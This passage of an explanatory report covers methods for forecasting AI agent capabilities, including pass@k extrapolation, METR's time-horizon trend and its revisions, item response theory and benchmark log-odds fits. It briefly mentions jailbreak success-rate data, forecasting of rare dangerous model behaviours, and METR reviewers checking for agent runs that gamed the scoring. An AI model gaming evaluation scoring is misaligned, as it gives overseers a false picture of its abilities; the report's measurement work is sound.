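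This regular growth is surprising, because the chance of failing every attempt at any single task falls much faster than the unsolved share does. If the solve rate is 10%, that chance is 35% after ten attempts and 0.003% after a hundred. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the difference to the hardest tasks. The agent quickly solves the easier ones, and progress then depends on a shrinking group with very low success rates. They proved that the unsolved share after k attempts follows a power law, falling in proportion to k⁻ᵇ (with b now positive), only if the density of success rates p near zero follows pᵇ⁻¹. In the third set above, b is 0.5, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides the unsolved share by roughly three, as when it falls from 20% after 100 attempts to about 6.5% after 1,000.

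Forecasters can therefore fit the distribution of success rates across tasks, rather than a curve through the pass@k values. On artificial data with a known exponent b, Schaeffer and colleagues found that this reduced the relative error in b about tenfold. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, then improved the fit. They assume that the success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities with two parameters, α and β. The probability of c successes in n attempts at a task is then

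C(n, c) × B(c + α, n − c + β) / B(α, β)

where B is a standard mathematical function, the beta function. The forecaster chooses the α and β that make the observed counts most likely, then averages 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ over the fitted distribution. Kazdan and colleagues also direct each new attempt to a task with the fewest successes so far, because easy tasks contribute little information about pass@k at large k.

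To test this, they used records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems in mathematics, programming and "jailbreaking" (getting a model to ignore its safeguards). They gave each method roughly 1 to 100 attempts per problem and used it to predict pass@k for k up to 1,000. The most common method, fitting a straight line to the logarithms of pass@k and k, often gave predictions above 100%. The earlier distribution method consistently underestimated pass@k at large k. The new method gave the most accurate predictions across models and task sets, although the researchers could not isolate how much the choice of attempts contributed on real data.

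These extrapolations all assume independent attempts with a fixed chance of success, so they don't cover an agent that learns from its earlier failures. A beta distribution also assumes that every task has a nonzero chance of success, which implies that enough attempts will solve the whole set. That is wrong if the set contains tasks that are broken or require a skill the agent lacks. Testing can't easily show that an agent will never solve a task, since even 10,000 failures in a row only show that the success rate is probably below 0.03%.

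For dangerous behaviours, the important question is often whether a model will produce one even once across a huge number of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) starts from each test query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the query produces the behaviour. It then projects how the risk grows with the scale of deployment, using extreme-value statistics, which hydrologists use to estimate the size of rare floods. This risk depends on the queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, whereas pass@k at large k depends on the tasks with the lowest success probabilities. The method could therefore help to forecast the first success at any of many dangerous tasks, but it would be of little use for forecasting when an agent will solve all of them. The paper also leaves open whether its test queries represent the most extreme ones, and its forecasts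 lack uncertainty estimates.

### Does the next model succeed reliably?

Cotra reported on the blog Planned Obsolescence that, of the 19 METR software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably. If we use the shortcut of assuming that a successor will reliably solve every task the current model solves sometimes, we would predict that the next model will reliably solve at least 74% of these tasks, compared with 21% for Opus 4.6. The suite was already nearly saturated, so it may not be able to show how quickly later models closed the gap between occasional and reliable success.

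Forecasters can also count the tasks that any model has solved. In runs by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, 87% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were each solved by at least one model, while the best single score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%. Epoch AI estimates that 5 to 10% of the questions are flawed, so 87% is close to the most that any agent could legitimately score. But the share solved by any model can only rise as more models attempt the tasks, and it includes lucky successes and incorrect repairs that lenient tests accepted. It is better used as evidence of which tasks are possible than as a forecast of the next model's score.

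There is little direct evidence on how fast such gaps close. On AISI's 32-step network attack, Mythos Preview's solve rate doubled in about a month. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues), an AISI study from June 2026, provides broader evidence. It compared three successive models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) with three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). The models attempted up to 100 tasks from each of five sets: command-line work, software repairs, research-level mathematics, medical conversations and expert questions. Each model made ten attempts per task. In half of those attempts, it received feedback after each submission, which was a partial score for the medical set and whether the answer was right for the others. The researchers also analysed earlier results from ten models on 71 hacking exercises.

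They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two attempts succeeded, and defined reliability as the success rate on those tasks. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six sets and were more reliable on every set except the medical one. Average reliability understates the improvement, because newer models reached harder tasks, which should have lowered their average. On the hacking, mathematics and command-line tasks, reliability improved most on the hardest tasks.

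This supports the shortcut as a general tendency. But the analysis doesn't follow each task from occasional success in one model to reliable success in the next, so it doesn't measure how often the first leads to the second. There are also exceptions, such as GPT-6 Astra, which did worse than GPT-5.4 on the business tasks.

Reinforcement learning gives one reason to expect the tendency. A developer has a model attempt tasks, then adjusts it to make its successful attempts more likely. Kazdan and colleagues point out that the developer has to sample enough attempts at difficult problems to get some successes. A model with a 1% solve rate has about a 47% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, while a model with a solve rate of zero has no chance. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on the pass-or-fail results from their test environment, and its average solve rate rose from 51.7%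 to 60.8%. Before training, the model had solved 89% of the tasks at least once in twenty attempts, so training closed about a quarter of the gap between its average solve rate and that 89%.

Other things being equal, agents should therefore become reliable sooner on tasks they occasionally solve than on tasks they have never solved. But having no successes so far doesn't prove that success is far away, as the sudden jump on AISI's Zero Energy network showed.

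### Predicting a larger model from smaller ones

Hu and colleagues put numbers on the change from one model to the next. They trained a series of language models of increasing size and assumed that the success rate on a task follows

P(N) = exp(−c × N^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), c reflects the difficulty of the task, and α sets how fast success improves with size. They fitted the curve to models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and predicted the results of one with 2.4 billion. For HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, they predicted a success rate of 5.987%, and the model achieved 5.990%.

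That was the best of four such predictions. The others missed by 2% to 19% of the actual rate. In three of the four cases, fitting a separate curve to each problem worked much better than fitting one to the average, which again supports using per-task rates. The increase in model size was also small, a factor of 1.6, and the models were tiny by current standards. On five of eight further tasks, success rose faster with size than the formula allows. A more complicated formula could fit those curves afterwards, but the researchers did not predict them. They also proved that if every step of a task follows the formula, the whole task improves more slowly at larger sizes because the hardest step comes to dominate, so the formula may be unreliable for long agent tasks.

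Brown and colleagues found that when they plotted pass@k against the logarithm of k, models from the same family had curves of similar shape, with those of stronger models shifted to the left. If the shift is a factor of ten, the stronger model solves as much in one attempt as the weaker one does in ten. A forecaster who knew the usual shift between releases could then estimate the next model's solve rate from the current model's pass@k. However, they compared models of different sizes, mostly on short problems, and successive agents also differ in their training and scaffolds.

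### Larger budgets for each attempt

An agent may also fail because it ran out of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues gave each attempt on the five main sets between 5 and 30 million tokens. When a run became too long for the model to read, the scaffold replaced the older parts with a summary. Models could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and an attempt counted as a success if any answer was correct.

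| Task set | Usual budget, at most (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget (points) | One long attempt | At least one of ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
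| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The gains depended heavily on the task set. Testing mathematics agents with one million tokens would have underestimated them by about 12 points on average, though this result comes from only twelve tasks and varied widely between models. The usual budget was already large enough for software repairs, but all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens on the hacking exercises.

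Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, and on FrontierMath the scores of the two oldest models levelled off at smaller budgets than those of most later models. A trend measured at one small budget can therefore understate progress. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing model generations over the same wide range of budgets.

How an attempt ends also indicates whether more tokens would help. When models received feedback, 39% of failed attempts on TerminalBench used the whole budget, compared with 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. The other failed attempts ended because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer, so extra tokens alone would probably have changed little.

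The last two columns of the table compare two ways to use the same total budget. Ten short attempts were much better than one long attempt for expert questions and medical conversations, which involved no tools. Their advantage was much smaller on the other sets, where an agent needs many steps to make progress. The advantage also tended to be smaller for newer models on all five sets. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better with one long attempt on FrontierMath. Six models are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern is consistent with newer models depending less on luck.

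These percentages are higher than a user would see. A model that submitted a correct answer and then replaced it with a wrong one still got credit, and most solve rates fell when the researchers counted only the first or last submission. Brown and colleagues had found the same problem with repeated attempts. With 10,000 attempts at each problem, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for 98.4% of a set of mathematics problems, but common methods of choosing among its answers picked a correct one for only about 41% of the problems. A high pass@k is most useful for tasks such as software repairs and formal proofs, where a program can check each result.

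### Predicting the rest of a run from its beginning

If scores rise along a regular curve during a run, an evaluator could stop early and predict the rest. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues tested this at ByteDance in *EdgeBench* (July 2026). They reported results for five models on 134 tasks, including scientific analysis, large software projects, formal proofs and games. Each model worked on each task three times, for 12 hours each time. It could submit its work repeatedly and received feedback, and the researchers recorded its best score so far.

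Averaged over all tasks, the scores followed a log-sigmoid curve, which is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of time:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

S_max is the ceiling that the score approaches, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half that ceiling, and β controls how steeply it rises. With a ceiling of 60 points, a t_mid of one hour and a β of 1, an agent would score 40 after two hours, 48 after four and 55 after twelve. The fit had an average R² of 0.998, meaning that the curve accounted for 99.8% of the variation in the average score.

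The researchers then fitted the curve to the first 6.5 hours and predicted the remaining 5.5. The typical error was less than one point out of 100 for every model. This was an easy test, because average scores rose by only 2 to 4.5 points between hours 6 and 12. A forecast of no progress after hour 6 would still have been within five points at the end. Other S-shaped curves fitted the full runs almost as well, with typical errors of 0.40 points compared with 0.39 for the log-sigmoid. The data therefore offer little reason to trust one curve over another far beyond the observed hours, although the log-sigmoid also fitted smaller sets of runs that lasted 28 and 72 hours.

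The regularity also appears only in the average score. On individual tasks, scores stayed flat for hours, jumped or improved irregularly. *EdgeBench* explains the smooth average with a model in which each solved part of a task makes neighbouring parts easier, and warns that the law can fail when tasks contain strong bottlenecks. Tasks with such bottlenecks matter most for predicting when an agent will solve a whole set. Claude Opus 4.8 reached an average score of 51 out of 100 after 12 hours, but that average does not show how many tasks are nearly finished.

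Independent attempts can be a poor guide to what an agent could do with the same total time in one run. In one experiment on 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in a continuous 12-hour run, but only 36.1 when the 12 hours were split into six separate attempts and the best result was kept. In the continuous run, the agent built on its earlier work and feedback, which the pass@k formulas don't account for.

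*EdgeBench* also measured how this ability changes between models. On 18 tasks where the models started from similar scores, the number of points the best models gained in two hours doubled about every three months between September 2025 and April 2026. A forecaster needs this rate of improvement over calendar time to estimate a date, and the curve for a single run doesn't provide it. However, the trend covers less than eight months, and it cannot continue for long on the same tasks because the score has a fixed maximum.

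## From the length of tasks agents can do to the date they do longer ones

Unlike the scores in *EdgeBench*, the length of tasks agents can complete has no fixed maximum, as long as someone keeps building longer tasks. METR forecasts from this measure by estimating each model's time horizon, plotting the horizons against release dates and extending the trend. The graph is among the best known and most disputed in AI.

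### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the original procedure. It uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. In a nine-minute task, the agent has to fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation. In an eight-hour task, it has to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, with a target of 30 times the original speed.

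METR first hired professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience and timed them on the tasks. It recorded more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours (√(1 × 4)). Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no such timings.

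Each agent then attempted every task about eight times. METR scores each attempt as pass or fail. If a task has a continuous score, the agent passes by reaching a threshold based on human performance. The method therefore ignores steps completed in failed attempts and relies on how often the agent succeeds and the length of the tasks it solves. METR says on its results page that it now makes six runs per task and that reviewers check for runs in which the agent gamed the scoring.

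For each agent, the researchers fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of task length:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, T₅₀ is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR writes the same curve as σ(β(log T₅₀ − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A program finds the T₅₀ and β that make the agent's results most likely, giving less weight to tasks from large groups of similar ones. If T₅₀ is four hours and β is 1, the agent should solve 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks, 20% of 16-hour tasks and 11% of 32-hour tasks.

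The horizon at any other success rate p follows from the same two numbers:

Tₚ = T₅₀ × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is T₅₀ × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β is 1. A flatter curve has a smaller β and a wider gap between the two horizons. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizons were four to six times as long as the 80% horizons.

An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours may have a chance well above or below 50% on a particular two-hour task. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it estimated at the time to be 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that were 90 minutes to three hours long, GPT-5 solved about a third on every attempt, another third on none, and the rest on some.

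To get a trend, the researchers take the leading models and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against the release date. A straight line on this scale is exponential growth:

T₅₀(d) = T₅₀(0) × 2^(d/D)

where d is the time since the starting date and D is the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues estimated D at 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, so the gap between the horizons stayed roughly constant.

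### A forecast for 32-hour tasks

Suppose the best agent has a 50% horizon of four hours on 1 October 2025. That is close to METR's later estimates for GPT-5, released that August (3.6 hours), and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November (5.3 hours). A forecaster wants to know when agents will do tasks of 32 hours. The number of doublings needed is

log₂(t/T₅₀) + log₂(p/(1 − p))/β

For 50% success, the second term is zero, and going from four hours to 32 takes three doublings. For 80% success with β at 1, the second term adds two more, so the 80% horizon, which starts at one hour, has to double five times to reach 32 hours.

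| Target on 32-hour tasks | Doublings | Date if horizons double every 4 months | Date if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 3 | October 2026 | July 2027 |
| 80% success, if the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon | 5 | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 80% success, if it is a tenth | 6.3 | November 2027 | June 2029 |

The last row uses METR's data for Claude Opus 4.6, which show a much wider gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the model a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes, and its figures imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. The ratio between them is about ten, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6.

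However, the shape of the curve probably exaggerates the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. A logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very short tasks. When an agent does fail a few of them, the fitting program flattens the curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. To check this, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

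METR also tried giving all models the same β. This version made the best predictions for groups of tasks left out of the fit, and it gives a gap of about fivefold. With that gap, the forecast requires 5.4 doublings, which would take until July 2027 or November 2028. The fivefold gap seems a better basis for a forecast than the tenfold one.

Most task sets contain tasks of several lengths, so the forecaster has to average the curve over the tasks. For a set with tasks of 1, 4, 16 and 32 hours and an agent with a four-hour horizon and a β of 1, the expected solve rate is 40%. Three doublings of the horizon raise it to 76%. Reaching 90% takes about 4.8 doublings, or 19 months at the faster rate and 33 at the slower. The last few percentage points depend almost entirely on the longest tasks.

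### Why the estimated doubling time fell

The doubling time affects these dates more than any other input, and METR's published estimate has fallen from about seven months to less than four. Some of the fall comes from METR's choice of period and tasks. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated the trend.

| Models included | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, revised 228 tasks |
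|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the models released before 2023, so the first row of the revised column reuses their old estimates. The widely quoted doubling time of 4.3 months is the 131 days for models released since 2023. About half of the drop from 196 days to 131 comes from starting the trend in 2023, and the rest comes from revising the tasks.

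The revision made the trend steeper because it lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of new ones. The estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, and rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.5. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The confidence intervals for the two estimates of the doubling time since 2023 also overlap (129 to 211 days and 107 to 161 days), so the revision alone is weak evidence that progress was faster than METR had thought.

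The rate also differs between kinds of task. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified and found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. They suspect that SWE-bench Verified's time estimates are too low for the easier tasks. For cyberattacks, AISI first estimated a doubling time of eight months, then 4.7 months, and later models exceeded even the faster trend.

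Kinniment and colleagues published METR's next update on 20 November 2026, using a suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The doubling time of task length was about 3.6 months.

The change greatly affects long-range forecasts. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that agents would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. From 40 hours in November 2026, reaching that horizon takes about two more doublings, which at 3.6 months each would take until around July 2027.

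### What happened when METR ran short of hard tasks

An evaluator can estimate a 50% horizon well only with tasks both shorter and longer than it, including longer ones that the agent usually fails. By early 2026, METR had too few of the longer tasks. Its revised suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more and none over 30 hours. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the length of the rest.

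The confidence intervals became very wide. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 5.3 hours, with an interval of 2.8 to 12 hours. For Opus 4.6, Cotra gives an estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 12 times the bottom, or 3.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, the uncertainty about this one model equals more than 14 months of progress.

A few tasks could also change the estimate considerably. When METR left out the roughly 15% of its tasks that it had made public, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. The model had done exceptionally well on a handful of public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on them, and METR found no sign of memorisation. METR therefore attributes the difference to the small number of long tasks. In the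 same month, it corrected an error in its fitting program that had inflated recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already noted that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, and that much longer ones were needed. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November suite includes tasks with far longer estimated times and more open-ended ones.

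Saturation also weakens one of the main arguments for trusting the trend. Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the doubling time than in any single horizon, because a suite with easy tasks raises every model's horizon without changing the slope. This argument holds while all the models are well within the suite's range. Near the top of that range, errors mainly affect the newest models, which strongly influence the slope. The November figure of 3.6 months should be more reliable in this respect, but it comes from a different mix of tasks, so the change from 4.3 months may not be due to acceleration alone.

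### Item response theory

METR's curve is a special case of item response theory, which educational researchers developed to compare students who had taken different tests. The general form is

P(agent a solves task i) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αᵢ(θₐ − bᵢ)))

where θₐ is the agent's ability, bᵢ is the difficulty of the task, and αᵢ is how sharply the task separates weaker agents from stronger ones. An agent whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. With α at 1, an agent one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time and an agent two units above it 88%.

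The general method estimates all these numbers together from a table of which agents solved which tasks. A task is difficult if only the strongest agents solve it. METR instead sets each task's difficulty to the logarithm of the time it takes a human, and estimates only the agent's horizon and slope. Ability can then be measured in hours, but this assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount.

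*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested that assumption on results from 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks, using a flexible curve to relate human time to difficulty. The curve was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so 30-minute tasks were hardly more difficult for AIs than two-minute tasks. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

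This makes the trend since 2023 harder to interpret, because models crossed the flat region during that period. METR puts the horizon of the 2023 GPT-4 models at about 3.5 minutes and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at an hour. Some of that rise may reflect the flat region rather than fast progress. But the flat region can't explain all of the faster trend, because horizons kept growing quickly afterwards. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.6 a year later, the horizon rose from one hour to about 12 hours, doubling every 3.3 months. Even with the lower estimate of 7 hours 11 minutes for Opus 4.6, it doubled every 4.2 months.

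*BRIDGE*, from February 2026, uses item response theory to estimate how long untimed tasks would take people. It first estimates the difficulty of tasks from several sets using only the models' results. It then fits a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time for the tasks that people have been timed on, and uses that line to convert the other tasks' difficulties into hours. For example, if tasks at difficulty −1 take people 10 minutes and tasks at difficulty 1 take 160 minutes, each unit of difficulty multiplies the time by four, so a task at difficulty 2 would take about 11 hours.

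This is much cheaper than paying professionals, and it lets forecasters put existing task sets on the same scale as METR's. The researchers found that the 50% horizon doubled about every six months, close to METR's original estimate.

The inferred times are less reliable for individual tasks. If Fithian is right about the flat region, models' results are barely enough to tell a two-minute task from a 30-minute one. A task that is quick for people but hard for models gets an inferred time that is far too long. And if every model fails a task, we can tell that it is too hard for them, but not by how much.

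### Are the tasks realistic?

The most common criticism of METR's graph is that its tasks are too tidy. They come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people, unclear goals and knowledge of earlier work. Kwa and colleagues tested this by rating their longer tasks on 16 factors of "messiness", such as limited resources and a changing environment. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both.

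The researchers also asked agents and contractors to make some changes that METR needed in its own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and the agents' success rates were what one would expect from the contractors' times. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or a freelancer. If a forecaster's 32-hour task is 32 hours of work for someone who knows the project well, it could count as 160 to 576 hours on METR's scale. That would add 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, or 9 to 17 months at four months per doubling.

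Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is larger still. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons at 80% success were 33 times as long as the figure OpenAI had published about its own internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at the faster rate. However, Naam converted his horizons from a capability index, a single number that summarises a model's results on many tests, instead of using METR's direct measurements, so errors in the conversion could account for part of the gap.

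Other evidence suggests that long horizons on METR's tasks don't carry over to ordinary work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on work that Epoch AI's staff do, and none met the standard expected of an employee. METR found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when scoring is automatic. In its November update, the models also did poorly on the tasks requiring judgment.

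METR and Naam agree that agents do worse on real work but disagree about the trend. If agents' time horizon on real work is shorter by a constant factor, the forecaster only has to add a fixed delay. METR's results on messy tasks support a constant factor, as do its studies of other fields, which found similar exponential trends at different levels. If agents improve more slowly on real work, the delay grows over time. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is only about one doubling time, so this is weak evidence for a different trend, but it comes from the kind of work that METR's suite represents least well.

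### Are the human times good enough?

Many task lengths are based on only one or two successful attempts, or on none. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length and that 80% of its researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The longest listed times are probably too long, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated.

To see how much this matters, METR added more random error to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. With METR's standard curve, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 36%, or by 26% on the private tasks alone. With the same β for every model, it fell by only 6%, or 3% on the private tasks. METR considers such corrections very uncertain and can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

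Correcting for failed human attempts moves the horizons the other way. Of the 558 human attempts on the longer tasks in the original suite, only 286 succeeded, and METR ignored the time spent on the failures. A typical professional would probably need longer than those who succeeded. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

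A forecaster can tolerate errors of this size. If horizons double every four months and the true horizon is 36% below the estimate, the forecast is less than three months too early. Even a systematic error of a factor of 2.3, which ErnestScribbler considers possible, shifts the date by only about five months. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the long tasks would take a typical professional longer than METR's figures, and horizons would have grown faster than the graph shows.

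### Would other curves give different dates?

METR chooses one curve for how success falls with task length and another for how horizons grow over time. It tested the first choice by fitting about a dozen alternatives to the results of Opus 4.6. The reasonable ones differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and two in the 80% horizon. Most lowered the 50% horizon and many raised the 80% horizon, but the estimates generally stayed within the confidence intervals. Differences of this size would usually change a forecast by a few months.

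The choice of curve for growth over time matters more for distant dates. METR compared exponential growth with a straight line and with a hyperbolic curve, on which each doubling takes less time than the last. The exponential curve fit the horizons of models up to March 2025 much better than either. METR also rejects a curve that levels off, because horizons have shown no sign of slowing, so the data contain almost no information about where a ceiling might be.

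These are good reasons to start with an exponential, but METR made the comparison before the faster growth of the past year. If doublings are getting shorter, a constant rate gives dates that are too late. For example, five doublings take 20 months if each takes four months, but about 16 if the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The shrinking estimates of the doubling time are consistent with faster doublings, although changes to METR's tasks explain some of the decline.

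### Can a long task be many short ones?

A person might need 1,000 hours to solve 1,000 mathematics problems, but an agent that can solve one in an hour doesn't need a 1,000-hour horizon to solve them all. METR says it would count this as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its tasks are meant to be coherent pieces of work that nobody can trivially split up, such as debugging a complex system where each repair reveals a new fault.

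That answers the extreme case, but many long tasks fall in between. A large program consists of parts that a developer can build and test separately, even if they must eventually work together. An agent with a four-hour horizon and a β of 1 succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks, and the logistic curve gives it an 11% chance on a coherent 32-hour task. If the task is instead 32 separate one-hour parts and the agent gets one attempt at each, its chance of completing them all is below 0.1%. If an automated test can check each part and the agent can try each one up to three times, the chance rises to 77%, assuming that the attempts are independent.

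The human time is 32 hours in all three cases. Before applying METR's trend to a new task set, a forecaster therefore has to look at how the long tasks are built, especially whether the agent can check its work along the way.

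## From benchmark scores of earlier models to the date of a target score

METR's method requires data on how long each task takes a person, which many task sets lack. But laboratories and evaluators publish new models' scores on most task sets. A forecaster can extend the trend in those scores to estimate when the best score will reach a target, such as 90%.

### Why forecasters use log-odds

Suppose the best score on a set rose from 20% to 50% in eight months. A straight line through those scores reaches 90% after another 10.7 months and passes 100% less than three months later, which is impossible. Scores usually follow an S-shaped curve instead. They rise slowly while almost every task is too hard, faster in the middle, and slowly again when only the hardest tasks remain. Forecasters therefore convert each score p to log-odds before they extend the trend:

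log-odds(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Log-odds have no upper or lower limit. They are 0 at a score of 50%, 2.2 at 90% and 4.6 at 99%. If they grow by a constant amount b every month from a starting value a, the score after t months is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bt)))

This is the logistic curve, or sigmoid, that METR fits to task length, applied here to scores over time. It can be abbreviated as σ(a + bt).

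In the example, the odds of success rose from 1:4 to 1:1, a factor of four in eight months. A score of 90% means odds of 9:1, so the odds still have to grow ninefold. At the same pace, that would take 8 × ln 9 / ln 4 = 12.7 months. Going from 90% to 99% would take another 13.8 months, longer than the rise from 50% to 90%.

The curve makes sense if models improve steadily and most of a set's tasks are of medium difficulty. It works badly for a set that is half easy and half extremely hard, because the score will stall around 50% for a long time before rising again.

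Some evidence from real scores supports the sigmoid. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates the best score that models can reach on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, with a given amount of computing power for training. A sigmoid and a more flexible curve gave largely similar results. However, both curves related scores to computing power instead of the date, and the benchmark contains questions, not agent tasks.

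### Broken tasks and early scores

If 5% of the tasks are broken, no agent can legitimately score above 95%. The forecaster can allow for a ceiling L by using p/L in place of p in the log-odds formula. With L at 95%, the score in the example reaches 90% after 15.6 months instead of 12.7. With L at 92%, it takes 20 months, and with L at 90% or below, the score never gets there. The ceiling matters much less for lower targets: at 95%, it delays a score of 70% by only about nine days.

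The scores contain little information about the ceiling until models get close to it. Forecasters who want a date for a 90% score therefore need a separate estimate of how many tasks are broken.

Forecasts from low scores are even less certain. Suppose the best model solved two of a set's 100 tasks, and eight months later a new model solved five. If the log-odds kept growing at the same rate, the score would reach 90% in another 43 months. But if the first model had solved one task, it would take 25 months, and if it had solved three, 77 months. One lucky or unlucky attempt can therefore change the forecast by a year and a half or more. If the score had instead risen from 20% to 50% in those eight months, one task more or less at the start would change the date by less than a month.

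*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes a related problem with new, hard sets. Most scores on these sets lie on the flat lower part of the curve, and the researchers think this leads them to overestimate the sets' difficulty. Forecasts for such sets would then tend to be too late.

### Direct and two-step forecasts

A new task set may have scores from only a handful of models, but those models usually have scores on many other benchmarks. Apollo Research compared six forecasting methods, four of which use these other scores.

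The two direct methods fit a sigmoid to the scores on the target set:

y = σ(ax + b)

Here y is the score, and x is either the model's release date or the logarithm of its training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The fit uses only frontier models, which are those that no earlier model had beaten if x is the release date, or that no model with less training compute had beaten if x is compute. Developers often train small models for longer than is efficient, so Apollo Research adjusted the compute figures to make the models comparable.

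The other four methods take two steps. They first predict a measure of general ability, z, with a straight line, and then convert it into a score with a sigmoid:

z = cx + d

y = σ(ez + f)

The forecaster fits the line only to frontier models but fits the sigmoid to all models, assuming that ability translates into scores in the same way for strong and weak models. Two choices for x and two for z give four combinations.

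One choice for z is PC-1, the first principal component of a table of models' test scores. This is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The other choice is a model's Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Chatbot Arena calculates the ratings from these votes, and a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons.

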